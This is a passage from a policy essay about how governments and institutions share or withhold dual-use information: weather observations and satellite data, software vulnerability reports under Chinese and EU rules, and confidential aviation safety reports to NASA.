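| Response to a breach | The supplier may deny additional data to the offender | WMO monitors compliance and reports on it |

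The 1995 compromise gave suppliers less power to restrict data than it appears to. Under the resolution's guidelines, as WMO published them, a weather service could distribute the output of a global model regardless of any conditions on the input data. A product was supposed to carry the supplier's conditions only if it depended heavily on the additional data and someone could either easily extract those data from it or clearly identify their use. A supplier could retaliate only by withholding data it had no duty to share, so a commercial dispute did not justify cutting off basic observations.

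In both texts, "shall" binds governments less than the word suggests. The 1995 resolution recognizes governments' right to choose how, and how far, they make data available. The policy that WMO (2021) adopted keeps this right for governments that have "done their utmost" to comply, and adds a warning that "without reciprocity, international data exchange cannot be sustained." Core satellite data are whatever the operators have agreed to supply. According to an explanatory document from WMO (2023), the policy does not in principle create new obligations by itself. The obligations are in separate technical regulations, which members can change.

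A member that fails to share core data faces no automatic penalty. WMO's convention allows its congress to suspend a member that neglects its obligations, but suspension would not supply the missing readings. Many failures are also unintentional. In July 2016, ECMWF received midnight balloon reports from only 25 of Africa's 43 stations, and Ingleby and colleagues mention unreliable telecommunications and broken hydrogen generators among the causes of gaps around the world. The 2015 episode suggests that evidence of harm presented by a respected forecasting centre can work better than a legal threat. WMO (2026) announced in November that its members had agreed to tighten standards and oversight of the exchange.

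### Secrecy in wartime and the satellite-denial clause

Weather data had great military value before satellites. When the Second World War began in 1939, the belligerents encrypted their weather reports or stopped publishing them. Europe's weather comes mostly from the west, so the Allies could track it across the Atlantic while Germany could not. Germany instead gathered data from reconnaissance flights, submarines and secret stations in the Arctic. In October 1943, a German submarine crew set up an automatic weather station on the coast of Labrador, in what is now Canada.

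The closest modern equivalent is a clause about American instruments on European satellites. EUMETSAT, the intergovernmental organization that runs Europe's weather satellites, operates the Metop series. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) supplied four of the 11 instruments on each early Metop satellite. Shortly before the first launch in 2006, the two organizations signed a Data Denial Implementation Plan. SpaceNews attributed the agreement partly to NOAA's plan to merge its satellite programme with the Pentagon's, which had made cooperation with Europe more sensitive for the military.

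EUMETSAT's *EPS Data Denial Guide* (2009) describes the procedure for withholding American data. In a crisis or war, NOAA tells EUMETSAT which American data to deny and to which users or regions. EUMETSAT encrypts the satellite's broadcast to ground stations and gives new keys only to authorized users. It also blocks unauthorized users from its relay service. The denial covers only data less than three hours old and should not last more than 120 days unless the parties explicitly extend it. The seven European instruments keep transmitting to everyone.

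Approved public users in the United States and in EUMETSAT's member and cooperating states, typically weather services and defence authorities, never lose access. In 2006 this protected the weather services of 30 European countries. EUMETSAT's director-general told SpaceNews that NOAA had the unilateral right to order a cut-off elsewhere. In a cut-off, even ordinary users outside the target area might wait up to 36 hours for a new key, and anyone who had not registered in advance would lose the American data entirely.

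The method is far more selective than anything the United States can do with the open GPS signal, since EUMETSAT can exclude one user without cutting off its neighbours. But the three-hour limit confines its effect to military and other urgent uses. A pilot needs current information on cloud over a target, while a five-day forecast loses much less if some of its data arrive a few hours late. A NOAA official said at the time that he hoped the agency would never use the plan.

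The denial clause may matter less in future. NOAA and EUMETSAT's *Agreement on a Joint Polar System*, signed in 2015, covers the next generation of satellites and provides American data to users elsewhere under the US "full and open" policy. It contains no denial clause, although it leaves security requirements to separate documents. It also does not ask NOAA to supply instruments for the new Metops, and the United States cannot use a clause about its own instruments to deny data from satellites that carry none.

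### Cutting Russia off from satellite data

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, European institutions restricted weather data without using the American clause. On the European Commission's instructions, EUMETSAT first stopped sending data from EU satellites to Russia and Belarus, but it kept relaying other data. On 22 March its member states suspended cooperation with Roshydromet, including data exchange and training, and suspended the licences of all Russian and Belarusian users (EUMETSAT, 2022). Levinson reported that day in a Reuters article, *West curbs Russia’s access to weather data*, that there were 21 users in Russia.

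The institutions gave different reasons for withholding data from Russia. Britain's Met Office withdrew aviation weather information so that Russia could not use it in the war. Weapons experts told Reuters that current wind data could help an army plan a chemical or biological attack without harming its own troops. ECMWF also stopped supplying Russia, but said it was following the spirit of European sanctions and that its decision had nothing to do with how Russia used the data. EUMETSAT would not explain its motives. None of them publicly offered to restore the data in return for a particular concession, so the withdrawals look more like sanctions and military precautions than bargaining threats.

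The basic exchange continued. WMO's congress did not formally decide to limit data for Russia, although Ukraine had written to the organization to express concern. EUMETSAT said it would keep providing essential data worldwide under WMO's rules, but would not say whether Russians would receive them. It said the suspension fell within WMO's policy framework, a defensible reading because the policy lets satellite operators help decide which of their data count as core.

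Russia appears to have kept sending its balloon reports. Slides by Ingleby (2023) track high-resolution reports up to July 2023 and mention interruptions in Brazil and Mexico but none in Russia. This is weak evidence because the slides are about data quality, not politics.

The damage to Russia is also hard to measure. Three days after the suspension, Roshydromet's head said it would have practically no effect on forecasts because his staff were using other satellites, mainly Russian ones. He had an obvious reason to play down the loss, and the service was still checking the quality of the replacement data when Interfax's *Quality of weather forecasts in Russia hasn't changed* (2022) reported his claim. The suspension also hurt Europe. EUMETSAT had approved an arrangement to receive data from Arctica-M, a Russian satellite whose orbit gives it a good view of the Arctic, and the suspension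 covered all data exchange with the satellite's operator.

### Budget cuts, security rules and the 2025 microwave data

Lack of money has removed far more observations than political pressure has. The number of Russian sites launching weather balloons fell by 65 to 70 percent between January 1994 and December 1999, largely because of budget restrictions, according to *NCEP/EMC observing system experiment (OSE)*, an American study of the effect on forecasts. In March 2025 the United States cut launches at six sites from two a day to one. The National Weather Service's *Reduction of Radiosonde Observations (RAOB) to One Flight Per Day* (2025) attributes the cut to a lack of staff. ABC News' *Experts say US weather forecasts will worsen as DOGE cuts balloon launches* reported reduced or cancelled launches at 11 American sites, about one in nine, after the government had dismissed hundreds of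 NOAA workers. American forecasters were the first to lose these data, so pressure on other countries is an implausible motive.

China's restrictions come from security law. Since 2007, foreigners who want to collect weather data in China have needed official approval and a Chinese partner, and they may not send the data abroad without permission. In October 2023 the Ministry of State Security said it had found hundreds of illegal weather stations with foreign links, some near military sites. A weather station can raise concerns about spying because its readings come with an exact location and may describe conditions at an airfield or missile range. The restrictions target private channels and leave China's official contributions to WMO in place.

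An American decision in 2025 was harder to interpret. The military satellites of the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program carry microwave sensors that work through cloud. Forecasters use the data to examine the structure of hurricanes, and climate scientists use them to track sea ice. On 25 June, NOAA's *Suspension of All Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP) Data* (2025) announced that the Navy centre that processed the data would permanently stop distributing them within five days.

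The government then postponed the cutoff by a month. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that officials had mentioned a cybersecurity risk, and that a Navy spokesperson said the programme no longer met the Navy's requirements for modern information technology. Two days before the new deadline, NOAA's *Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP) Data Distribution Extended Beyond July 31, 2025* (2025) announced that the data would keep flowing. The Navy promised to continue sharing it until the sensor failed or the programme ended in September 2026. In Navy Times' *In reversal, Navy will share satellite data with NOAA until fall 2026* (2025), a Navy spokesperson said that government partners had objected and that officials had found a way to modernize without stopping the data.

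Poor coordination is a better explanation than coercion, because no one made a demand of any other country and the cut would have hurt American hurricane forecasters in the middle of the storm season. The episode still exposed a weakness in the formal rules. In the 2015 agreement, NOAA had promised to pass EUMETSAT all the data from these satellites, but a Navy computing centre could have left NOAA with none to pass on. The denial plan for Metop protected European weather services from a deliberate cut-off in wartime, but they had no comparable protection from an administrative decision with five days' notice.

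Users had a partial substitute. The US National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC) has extended its sea-ice record, which begins in 1978, with data from AMSR2, a Japanese microwave sensor. The AMSR2 data in this record go back to 2023, so researchers can compare the two sources over more than two years and correct for differences between them. If the original data had ended abruptly in June 2025, they would have had much less overlap.

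### Why the exchange has mostly held

Weather services themselves prefer to explain the exchange by mutual need, and this fits part of what happened in 2022. European institutions cut Russia off from satellite products, where it had relatively little to offer in return. The exchange of basic observations, in which Russian weather balloons improve forecasts across the hemisphere, seems to have continued. But mutual need alone cannot be enough to sustain the exchange, because governments stopped sharing in 1939, when forecasters had no satellites and depended on foreign stations more than they do now.

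Overlapping sources explain the difference better. A country that hides its weather reports today conceals little, because several other countries' satellites observe the air above it. The same overlap limits what anyone can gain by withholding data. ECMWF has tested forecasts that used only satellite and ground radar observations, leaving out all balloons, ships, aircraft and weather stations worldwide. In the northern hemisphere, its AI model's five-day forecast became about as accurate as its forecast for five days and six hours had been with all the data. No single government could cause a loss that large by withholding its own readings. The overlap is thinner in some places, such as Siberia in winter.

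Partly because of this overlap, withholding weather data also makes a poor threat. In the min(*L*, *S*) formula, the loss *L* is small in peacetime. Forecast errors that are 4 to 10 percent larger can lead to deaths in a bad storm, but a government can hardly demand a major concession in return for removing them. The damage appears only in averages over many forecasts, so nobody could see it on any one day. It is also hard to limit to hostile countries. If Russia withheld its balloon readings, the errors would drift over the Pacific and affect friendly countries too.

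Weather data becomes much more valuable to armed forces that need to know the weather within hours, and governments have written their exceptions for that situation. The overlap between countries' measurements and the data's otherwise low value together explain the record better than goodwill or WMO's rules do. They also imply that the exchange is most at risk where only one country can take good measurements.

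### Open data and AI forecasts

Weather data exchange has recently become more open. ECMWF used to charge for much of its output but opened its full catalogue of real-time forecasts in October 2025. Snell (2026), in *Supporting national meteorological and hydrological services*, reports that ECMWF also offers a forecast dataset free to all WMO members, which still include Russia.

AI forecasting has made the shared data more valuable. ECMWF has run its own AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025, and the AI model's errors in the middle and upper troposphere are mostly 10 to 25 percent smaller. The AI model was trained on a reconstruction of past weather built from decades of shared observations. Each forecast also starts from an estimate of current conditions, which the physics-based system still calculates from that day's observations. When ECMWF removed observations,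 the AI model usually lost more accuracy than the physics-based one, and in the tropics the percentage loss was sometimes twice as large, though the AI model remained more accurate overall.

The archive gives governments little leverage, because they cannot take back data that others have already copied. They can still withhold live observations, which may become more important. ECMWF is developing a system that learns directly from observations, without a physics-based model to fill the gaps. When some types of data were missing, a very early version lost up to 100 times as much accuracy as the physics-based model, although better training may reduce this.

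Changes in how weather services deliver data could matter as much as the rules for sharing it. In September 2026 the National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 26-63* (2026) asked for comments on a plan to retire its satellite broadcast as early as August 2027 and move to cloud services, citing efficiency and reliability. A satellite broadcast, like the GPS signal, does not reveal who receives it, whereas a cloud service can require an account, record what each user downloads and refuse particular users. The notice proposes none of these controls, but an agency that adopted them would gain the panopticon and chokepoint effects that a broadcast lacks.

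## Software flaw reports as warnings that can be used to attack

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never allowed, such as read private files or take over the machine. People who find one usually report it privately to the program's maker and don't publish it until the maker has written a fix, called a patch. If they published earlier, attackers would learn of the flaw before users could install a patch. The facts that help the maker fix the flaw also help an attacker exploit it, so a report of an unpatched flaw is dual-use information, much like a report that an AI model has a dangerous capability.

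In *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) explain why military and intelligence hackers want a large stock of unpatched flaws. Hackers rarely know in advance what software their next target will use, so a wide choice lets them act faster and against more targets. But the stock shrinks quickly as flaws are patched. The study cites an average of nine days between report and patch in 2018–19.

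The number of unpatched flaws in a store is roughly the number that arrive each day multiplied by the number of days each stays unpatched. An agency that receives 2,000 reports a year, with patches after nine days, holds about 49 unpatched flaws at any time. If patches took 90 days, it would hold about 490. A government can therefore enlarge its store by collecting more reports or by letting the makers learn of flaws later. (Many users install patches late, so old flaws keep some value too.)

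### The shared list and its American funding

Defenders need a common name for each flaw so that a warning in Japan and a patch in Germany refer to the same thing. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list has supplied these names since 1999. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs it with money from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In 2023 nearly 300 organizations could assign CVE numbers, and no one could compel anyone who found a flaw to report it to them. The list describes flaws that are already public, so it is much less useful to an attacker than a store of secret ones.

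On 15 April 2025 MITRE confirmed that its funding to run the CVE list would lapse the next day. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported that MITRE told the security journalist Brian Krebs it would keep existing records online but add no new ones after 16 April. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported that CISA extended the contract late on 15 April. The extension was for 11 months. The US government had made no demands, so this was a budget failure like those that have deprived forecasters of weather data. But it showed every user of the list that one agency could stop it.

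Several substitutes followed. Members of the CVE board announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the list. Energy Central's *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying*, a commentator's post, claims that the foundation had lined up more than enough money to replace a $40 million contract. Private firms reserved blocks of CVE numbers. The EU opened its own vulnerability database, but an EU directive had required one since 2022, so the scare in April can't have been its only cause. Copying a public list is easier than getting everyone to use the same one. Otherwise, defenders have to work out which entries match across two sets of numbers.

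By 2026 the immediate danger of a funding lapse had passed. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and that, according to sources, the programme appeared to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. According to minutes of a January meeting, the CVE board heard there would be "no funding cliff in March". But even board members don't know the contract's terms, according to a summary of the article on daily.dev. The list still depends on one government, and its users cannot check how firm that government's commitment is.

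### China's 48-hour rule

In 2017 China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, stopped Chinese researchers from travelling to foreign hacking competitions, where contestants won large prizes for revealing flaws that makers then fixed. The same year, the head of Qihoo 360, a large Chinese security company, said flaws were "important strategic resources" that should stay in the country. The government could still collect only the flaws that people chose to submit.

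That changed in September 2021, when the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect. A company doing business in China must now report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering it, usually before a patch exists. Independent researchers may not publish an unpatched flaw unless they coordinate with the maker and the ministry. Once they contact the maker, it has 48 hours to report the flaw. The ministry passes the reports to the Ministry of Public Security and to CNCERT/CC, the national centre for computer emergencies.

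The rules also bar finders from publicly exaggerating a flaw's severity or releasing code that demonstrates how to exploit it. During major state events, finders need the Ministry of Public Security's consent to publish details, according to *China vulnerabilities as a strategic resource* (2024), a report by the French security firm Intrinsec.

The rules prohibit disclosing unpublished flaws to foreign entities other than the product's maker, so a Chinese researcher may tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows but may not tell a foreign government or security firm. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, a report by Recorded Future, an American company that sells intelligence on hackers, describes the prohibition more broadly, as covering disclosure to foreign entities. In practice, telling the maker may not be enough. In December 2021 regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it had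 not told the ministry about a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software. Alibaba had not made Log4j, but one of its engineers had found the flaw and told the foreign foundation that maintains the program.

The rules may also help Chinese defenders. Cary and Del Rosso point out that if security companies can read the reports, they can learn to detect attacks before a patch is ready, which would be an advantage over the American system. They could not confirm that companies have this access, because the ministry's platform admits only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number.

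### From the ministry to the security service

Cary and Del Rosso used membership lists, handbooks and procurement records to trace where the reports go. CNCERT/CC runs its own database and shares it with partner organizations, which are supposed to build the information into security products. One partner is the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Another is Beijing Topsec, a military contractor linked to the hacking of the American health insurer Anthem. A company's compulsory report can therefore reach the intelligence service after passing through only two bodies, the industry ministry and CNCERT/CC.

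This is good evidence of access but not of use, because the study does not trace any report from a company to an attack. Other accounts are less cautious. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states that the security ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. In 2022 Microsoft reported that Chinese state groups were using more previously unknown flaws and called the new rules a likely cause. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) took this as a sign that earlier fears had probably come true, but Cary and Del Rosso warn that less than a year of data is not enough to establish a trend.

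The security ministry also receives flaw reports that do not depend on the 48-hour rule, through the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD), which it runs. The database's private partners grew from 15 companies in 2016 to 151 in 2023. A top-tier partner must employ at least 20 researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso calculated that, in total, the partners must employ at least 1,190 researchers and submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. These totals are what the companies have agreed to, not a count of what they delivered, because the database does not identify which flaws came from them.

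Some evidence suggests that makers also learn of flaws late or never. From 2018 to 2020, CNCERT/CC's database listed a few hundred new flaws a year in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. In 2022 it listed ten. CNCERT/CC publishes a flaw only after it has been patched, so Cary and Del Rosso infer that the industry ministry was not passing reports on to the makers. At least one foreign maker told them that it submitted its own flaws as required, received no reports of other people's findings, and saw far fewer reports from China than before. This evidence is thin, and researchers may have reported fewer flaws. But if the inference is correct, those flaws stay unpatched for much longer than nine days, and the government has a larger store of them.

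### Delayed warnings and altered dates

An earlier study, Recorded Future's *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* (November 2017), tested whether the security ministry was interfering with its own public database, CNNVD. It compared CNNVD with the US National Vulnerability Database for 17,940 flaws disclosed over two years. CNNVD was usually faster, taking 13 days on average to publish a flaw, compared with 33 for the US database. Recorded Future then looked for exceptions and found 268 flaws, 1.5 percent of the total, that the US database had published within six days and CNNVD only after more than 28.

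About 43 percent of these late entries were high-severity flaws, compared with only a third of all the flaws. CNNVD also published some flaws in a suspicious order. The network equipment maker Cisco announced a group of flaws on 5 April 2017, and CNNVD published the minor ones after 42 days and the more serious ones after 148. In another case, CNNVD took 57 days to list a Microsoft Office flaw while a suspected Chinese group was using it to attack analysts at Russian and Central Asian financial firms. Recorded Future concluded that the ministry probably assessed serious flaws for its own use before publishing them.

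The company's second test is much weaker than it appears, because it mostly shows that American officials publish important flaws quickly. The company looked at 32 flaws used by malware linked to Chinese hackers and found that CNNVD had published only one of them first, compared with 43 percent of flaws in general. But CNNVD listed 30 of the 32 within six days, and it normally lists only 75 percent of flaws in that time. It was rarely first because the American database listed 31 of them within a day. The American database was also first for 11 of 13 flaws used by a group linked to the US National Security Agency.

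The strongest evidence is in Recorded Future's follow-up. *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* (2018) reported that CNNVD had changed the publication dates of 267 of the 268 late entries. The new dates were 57 days earlier on average, which hid the delays. Recorded Future had not published the full list of late entries, so whoever changed the dates had to find them independently. They also changed 72 of 75 newer late entries that the company had not yet identified when it published its first study. Recorded Future checked only some of the other entries and found no changes among them.

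Recorded Future has screenshots of two entries before and after the change, so the backdating is well established, though the motive is an inference. The company calls the changes a tacit confirmation that the ministry was screening flaws, but officials embarrassed by slow work might also have changed the dates to hide it. Either way, the backdating is falsifying, one of the five forms of pressure, although it misled the database's own readers. A Chinese company attacked through the Office flaw in May 2017 could later appear to have ignored a warning that CNNVD did not publish until June.

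The study provides little evidence about stockpiling because every flaw in it was already public elsewhere. The delays disadvantaged only people who relied on the Chinese database, most of them in China.

### Microsoft's early notice to security companies

Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, Microsoft tells security companies about flaws before it releases patches, so their products can block attacks from the first day. Members used to get at least 24 hours' notice, and at least a dozen of them were Chinese. Microsoft had a reasonable case for including the Chinese companies, because they protect many of its customers. Mei Danowski, a researcher quoted in The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025), said two of them, VenusTech and NSFOCUS, were among China's oldest security firms and had large global businesses.

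Most of the history in this table comes from *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), a Bloomberg report published in Claims Journal.

| Year | What is established | What is suspected |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Microsoft accused Hangzhou DPtech, a Chinese member, of breaking its confidentiality agreement | That the company's disclosure exposed a major Windows flaw, as Microsoft says |
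| 2021 | Hackers attacked Exchange, Microsoft's e-mail server software, worldwide; Microsoft blamed a Chinese espionage group | That at least two Chinese members leaked the flaws beforehand |
| 2025 | Hackers broke into more than 400 agencies and companies through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software | That a member leaked the flaws |

Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) attributes some of the SharePoint attacks to two Chinese state groups and others to a third group based in China that was spreading ransomware. Microsoft investigated whether the programme had leaked but would not discuss its findings, and a spokesperson said there were "multiple working theories". Attackers can also find flaws themselves.

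Microsoft restricted the programme in July 2025 anyway. Members in countries that require them to report flaws to the government no longer receive code demonstrating a flaw. Instead, they get a general written description when the patch comes out. They remain members, but their customers get protection later than other members' customers do.

China's 48-hour rule explains less of this history than Microsoft's wording suggests. The 2012 case came nine years before the rule. A member with only 24 hours' notice could also obey the rule without sending the ministry anything until after the patch was public. Only a member with more than 48 hours' notice would have to choose between the law and its contract. Cary raised a more general worry with Bloomberg, that Chinese companies have to respond to their government's incentives whatever the deadline. Qi An Xin, for example, belonged to Microsoft's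 programme and was also a partner that receives data from CNCERT/CC. That overlap doesn't prove a leak, but Microsoft had no good way to rule one out. By making reports compulsory, Beijing gave Microsoft a reason to distrust Chinese companies as a group, and they lost early warnings that helped to protect Chinese users.

### The EU's duty to report exploited flaws

Since 11 September 2026, the EU has had its own reporting duty under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers makers of almost any product that contains software and is sold in the EU. A maker files one report on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The report goes to ENISA and to one country's computer security team, usually in the country where the maker has its main EU base. That team forwards it to its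 counterparts wherever the product is available.

| | China (2021) | EU (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What must be reported | Flaws the company discovers | Flaws that a malicious actor has already exploited, and severe incidents |
| First deadline | 48 hours | 24 hours, with a fuller report at 72 hours |
| First recipient | The industry ministry | One national security team and ENISA |
| Who else receives it | The police ministry, CNCERT/CC and some of its partners | Security teams in other EU countries where the product is available |

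The EU's narrower reporting duty creates a smaller and less attractive store of flaws. At least one attacker is already using each flaw, and the software's maker has an urgent reason to patch it.

In October 2023, long before the duty took effect, 56 security experts (by the count of EFF, an American digital-rights group that joined them) wrote to the EU's lawmakers to object. Their letter, reproduced as R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), warned that dozens of government agencies would share a live database of unpatched flaws. The experts argued that agencies could use the database for spying, since almost no EU country had transparent oversight to stop them, and that hackers would try to steal it. Researchers might also stop reporting flaws if every report set off a wave of government notices. The experts wanted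 the EU to drop the duty, or else to ban intelligence and offensive uses of the reports, exempt flaws exploited only in good-faith research, and count the reporting deadline from the release of a patch.

The fear of theft has a strong precedent. In 2017 hackers published attack tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, and others used one of them to spread WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted British hospitals.

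The EU kept the 24-hour deadline but met some of the objections in other ways. The duty applies only when there is reliable evidence of a malicious actor, which excludes good-faith research. The first warning needs little more than a title and the names of the maker and product, according to the list of required fields in ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. At 72 hours the maker must describe the general nature of the flaw and the attack. The full description is due only in the final report, up to 14 days after a fix is available. This greatly reduces what a thief could learn, though the experts had argued that a skilled person can reconstruct a flaw just from knowing that it exists.

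The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) gives the EU's main reason for sharing the reports widely, which is that national teams need them to see the threats in their own territory and protect people there. It lets the first team delay passing on a report, or part of one, if sharing would do more harm than good and handling restrictions would not solve the problem. One of four further conditions must also hold:

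- The maker expects to have a fix within 72 hours.
- The report contains enough detail for someone to build an attack from it.
- A partial report is enough for the other teams to protect their countries.
- The team is acting as a go-between for a finder and a maker, who have not yet agreed to disclosure.

The first team can also withhold a report from a particular country's team if hackers have broken into that team's systems or its security is poor. If the platform itself is compromised, the first team can stop using it until ENISA has restored it.

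These rules protect reports on their way to national teams, but they do not apply to ENISA, which holds the central store the experts feared. ENISA receives everything unless the maker invokes one of a few exceptional grounds at the 72-hour stage, and even then it learns what the product is and the general nature of the attack. It relies on ordinary computer security to protect this information. ENISA promised to test the platform before launch and at intervals afterwards, and AISLE (2026), a security company, announced that it had used AI to review the platform's code. Neither the delegated regulation nor ENISA's guidance includes the ban on intelligence and offensive uses that the experts asked for. Without that ban, a future government that wanted to use the reports in those ways would face a weaker legal barrier.

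### What fast AI discovery changes

In *AI such as Mythos Preview raises the urgency of cross-border flows*, Swire, a law professor at Georgia Tech, cites a Cloud Security Alliance report that in 2026 AI began finding thousands of critical software flaws, across every major operating system and browser, and producing working attacks without human guidance. The average time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed attack that used it fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23.2 days in 2025. In 2026 a working attack took about 20 hours. Swire argues that defenders in friendly countries therefore need to share information across borders much faster, and that governments should not let data laws get in their way.

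His argument is strongest for signs of attack, such as records of suspicious network activity. An attack often appears in one country before it reaches others, and these records help defenders recognize it without teaching anyone how to carry it out. The case for sharing details of unpatched flaws is less clear, because the speed at which attacks can be built raises both the benefit and the risk. When an attack takes 20 hours to build, a day's early notice helps an honest security company more than it used to, but if the notice leaks, an attacker has enough time to strike before the patch exists.

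If AI lets many people find the same flaw within weeks, somebody is more likely to report it, and a government's secret copy loses its value sooner. But AI also gives makers far more flaws to patch. If reports increase tenfold while patching takes as long as before, any agency that collects the reports will hold ten times as many unpatched flaws. The EU's store should grow less than China's because the EU requires reports only of flaws that attackers have used, though faster attacks will increase that number too.

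Some companies have started to share tools for finding and fixing flaws. Risky Bulletin's *New Chinese cyber contractor identified* reports that 37 technology companies and open-source foundations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and Cisco, have formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open AI tools for defenders. They formed it after a hack at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security team could not use the leading commercial models to investigate. Defenders who depend on those models need permission from the models' owners during an attack. An open model that defenders can run themselves gives them an alternative.

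## Aviation safety reports and confidentiality that has lasted

A pilot who reports her own mistake may be giving the authorities evidence against her. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send such reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), run by NASA, which cannot punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can, says confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management. Both agencies have an interest in saying so, but pilots and other aviation workers evidently believe it, since they have filed more than 2.3 million reports.

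### A warning that did not reach other airlines

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud when its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, and all 92 people on board died. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. That crew reported it to United's internal safety programme, and United warned its other pilots. According to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), the FAA heard about it too, but there was no accepted way to warn the rest of the industry quickly.

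The FAA started its own reporting programme in spring 1975. Under the terms in its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the FAA would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved in a violation if any of them reported it within five days, except in cases of crime, accident, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But the reports went to the FAA itself, and the form offered anonymity only on request and "to the extent permitted by law".

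Most aviation organizations opposed the programme. The law journal article *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces their distrust to an earlier FAA study of near-collisions, whose participants believed the FAA had manipulated or left out their data. The FAA also ran a near-miss reporting scheme from 1968 to 1971 and withdrew its immunity after about a year. Reports then fell so sharply that the FAA abandoned the scheme.

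The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive and analyse the reports. Under their agreement, the FAA pays for the system and grants the waiver, and NASA runs it. NASA began work on 15 April 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold. The change of recipient explains the rise better than immunity does, because the FAA had already offered almost the same immunity in 1975. Eisenbraun, however, treats the rise as apparent confirmation that immunity was critical. The recipient was also not the only thing that changed. Pilots' and controllers' organizations agreed to recommend the new system after the FAA accepted changes such as removing airlines' names from the database.

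### The path of one report

Suppose a pilot misreads a clearance and climbs 500 feet above her assigned altitude, but nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. She describes the event online or on a paper form. An identification strip at the top of the form carries her name and contact details. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes most of what happens next:

1. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. NASA's analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
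2. If the report reveals a hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to an organization that could fix it.
3. They group the report with any others about the same event and decide whether it needs full analysis.
4. An analyst may telephone the pilot to clarify details. In 1979, about 16 percent of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70 percent of those reporters.
5. NASA removes all identifying details and returns the date-stamped strip to the pilot.
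6. After a final check, the fully analysed report enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

Analysts at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) may not contact other people to check a pilot's account, according to *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, which Reynard wrote while he was the system's director. The entries in NASA's *ASRS Database Online* are therefore unverified.

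The returned strip is the pilot's proof that she filed a report. NASA keeps no copy, so once it returns the strip, it has no name to disclose, even if a court demands one. NASA keeps her name until then because its analysts may need to call her. During those days her confidentiality depends on NASA's conduct and on the rules that bind the FAA.

### Protection from penalties

The pilot gets two separate protections. First, the FAA may not use her report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action. This ban is in federal regulations and has exceptions only for accidents and crimes. Second, the FAA may learn of her mistake in another way, such as from a controller. It can then still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions, listed in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021):

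- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found her responsible for another violation in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The waiver covers only the person named on the strip, so a pilot's report does not protect the first officer, even if the pilot says it is for both of them. Gilbert (2007), in *NASA Clarifies Its Aviation Safety Reporting System*, noted that NASA had received several such reports.

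| Case | Does NASA pass on the report with names? | Can the FAA use the report against the pilot? | Can the FAA penalize her using other evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake that meets all four conditions | No | No | No fine or suspension, but it can record a violation |
| Deliberate violation that is not a crime | No | No | Yes |
| Lack of competence, a recent violation or a late report | No | No | Yes |
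| Accident | Yes, to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA | Yes | Yes |
| Crime, such as drug running | Yes, to the Justice Department and the FAA | Yes | Yes |

The waiver has a weaker legal basis than the ban on using reports. It appears in an advisory circular that, by its own terms, does not have the force of law. In March 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver. He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. He also complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

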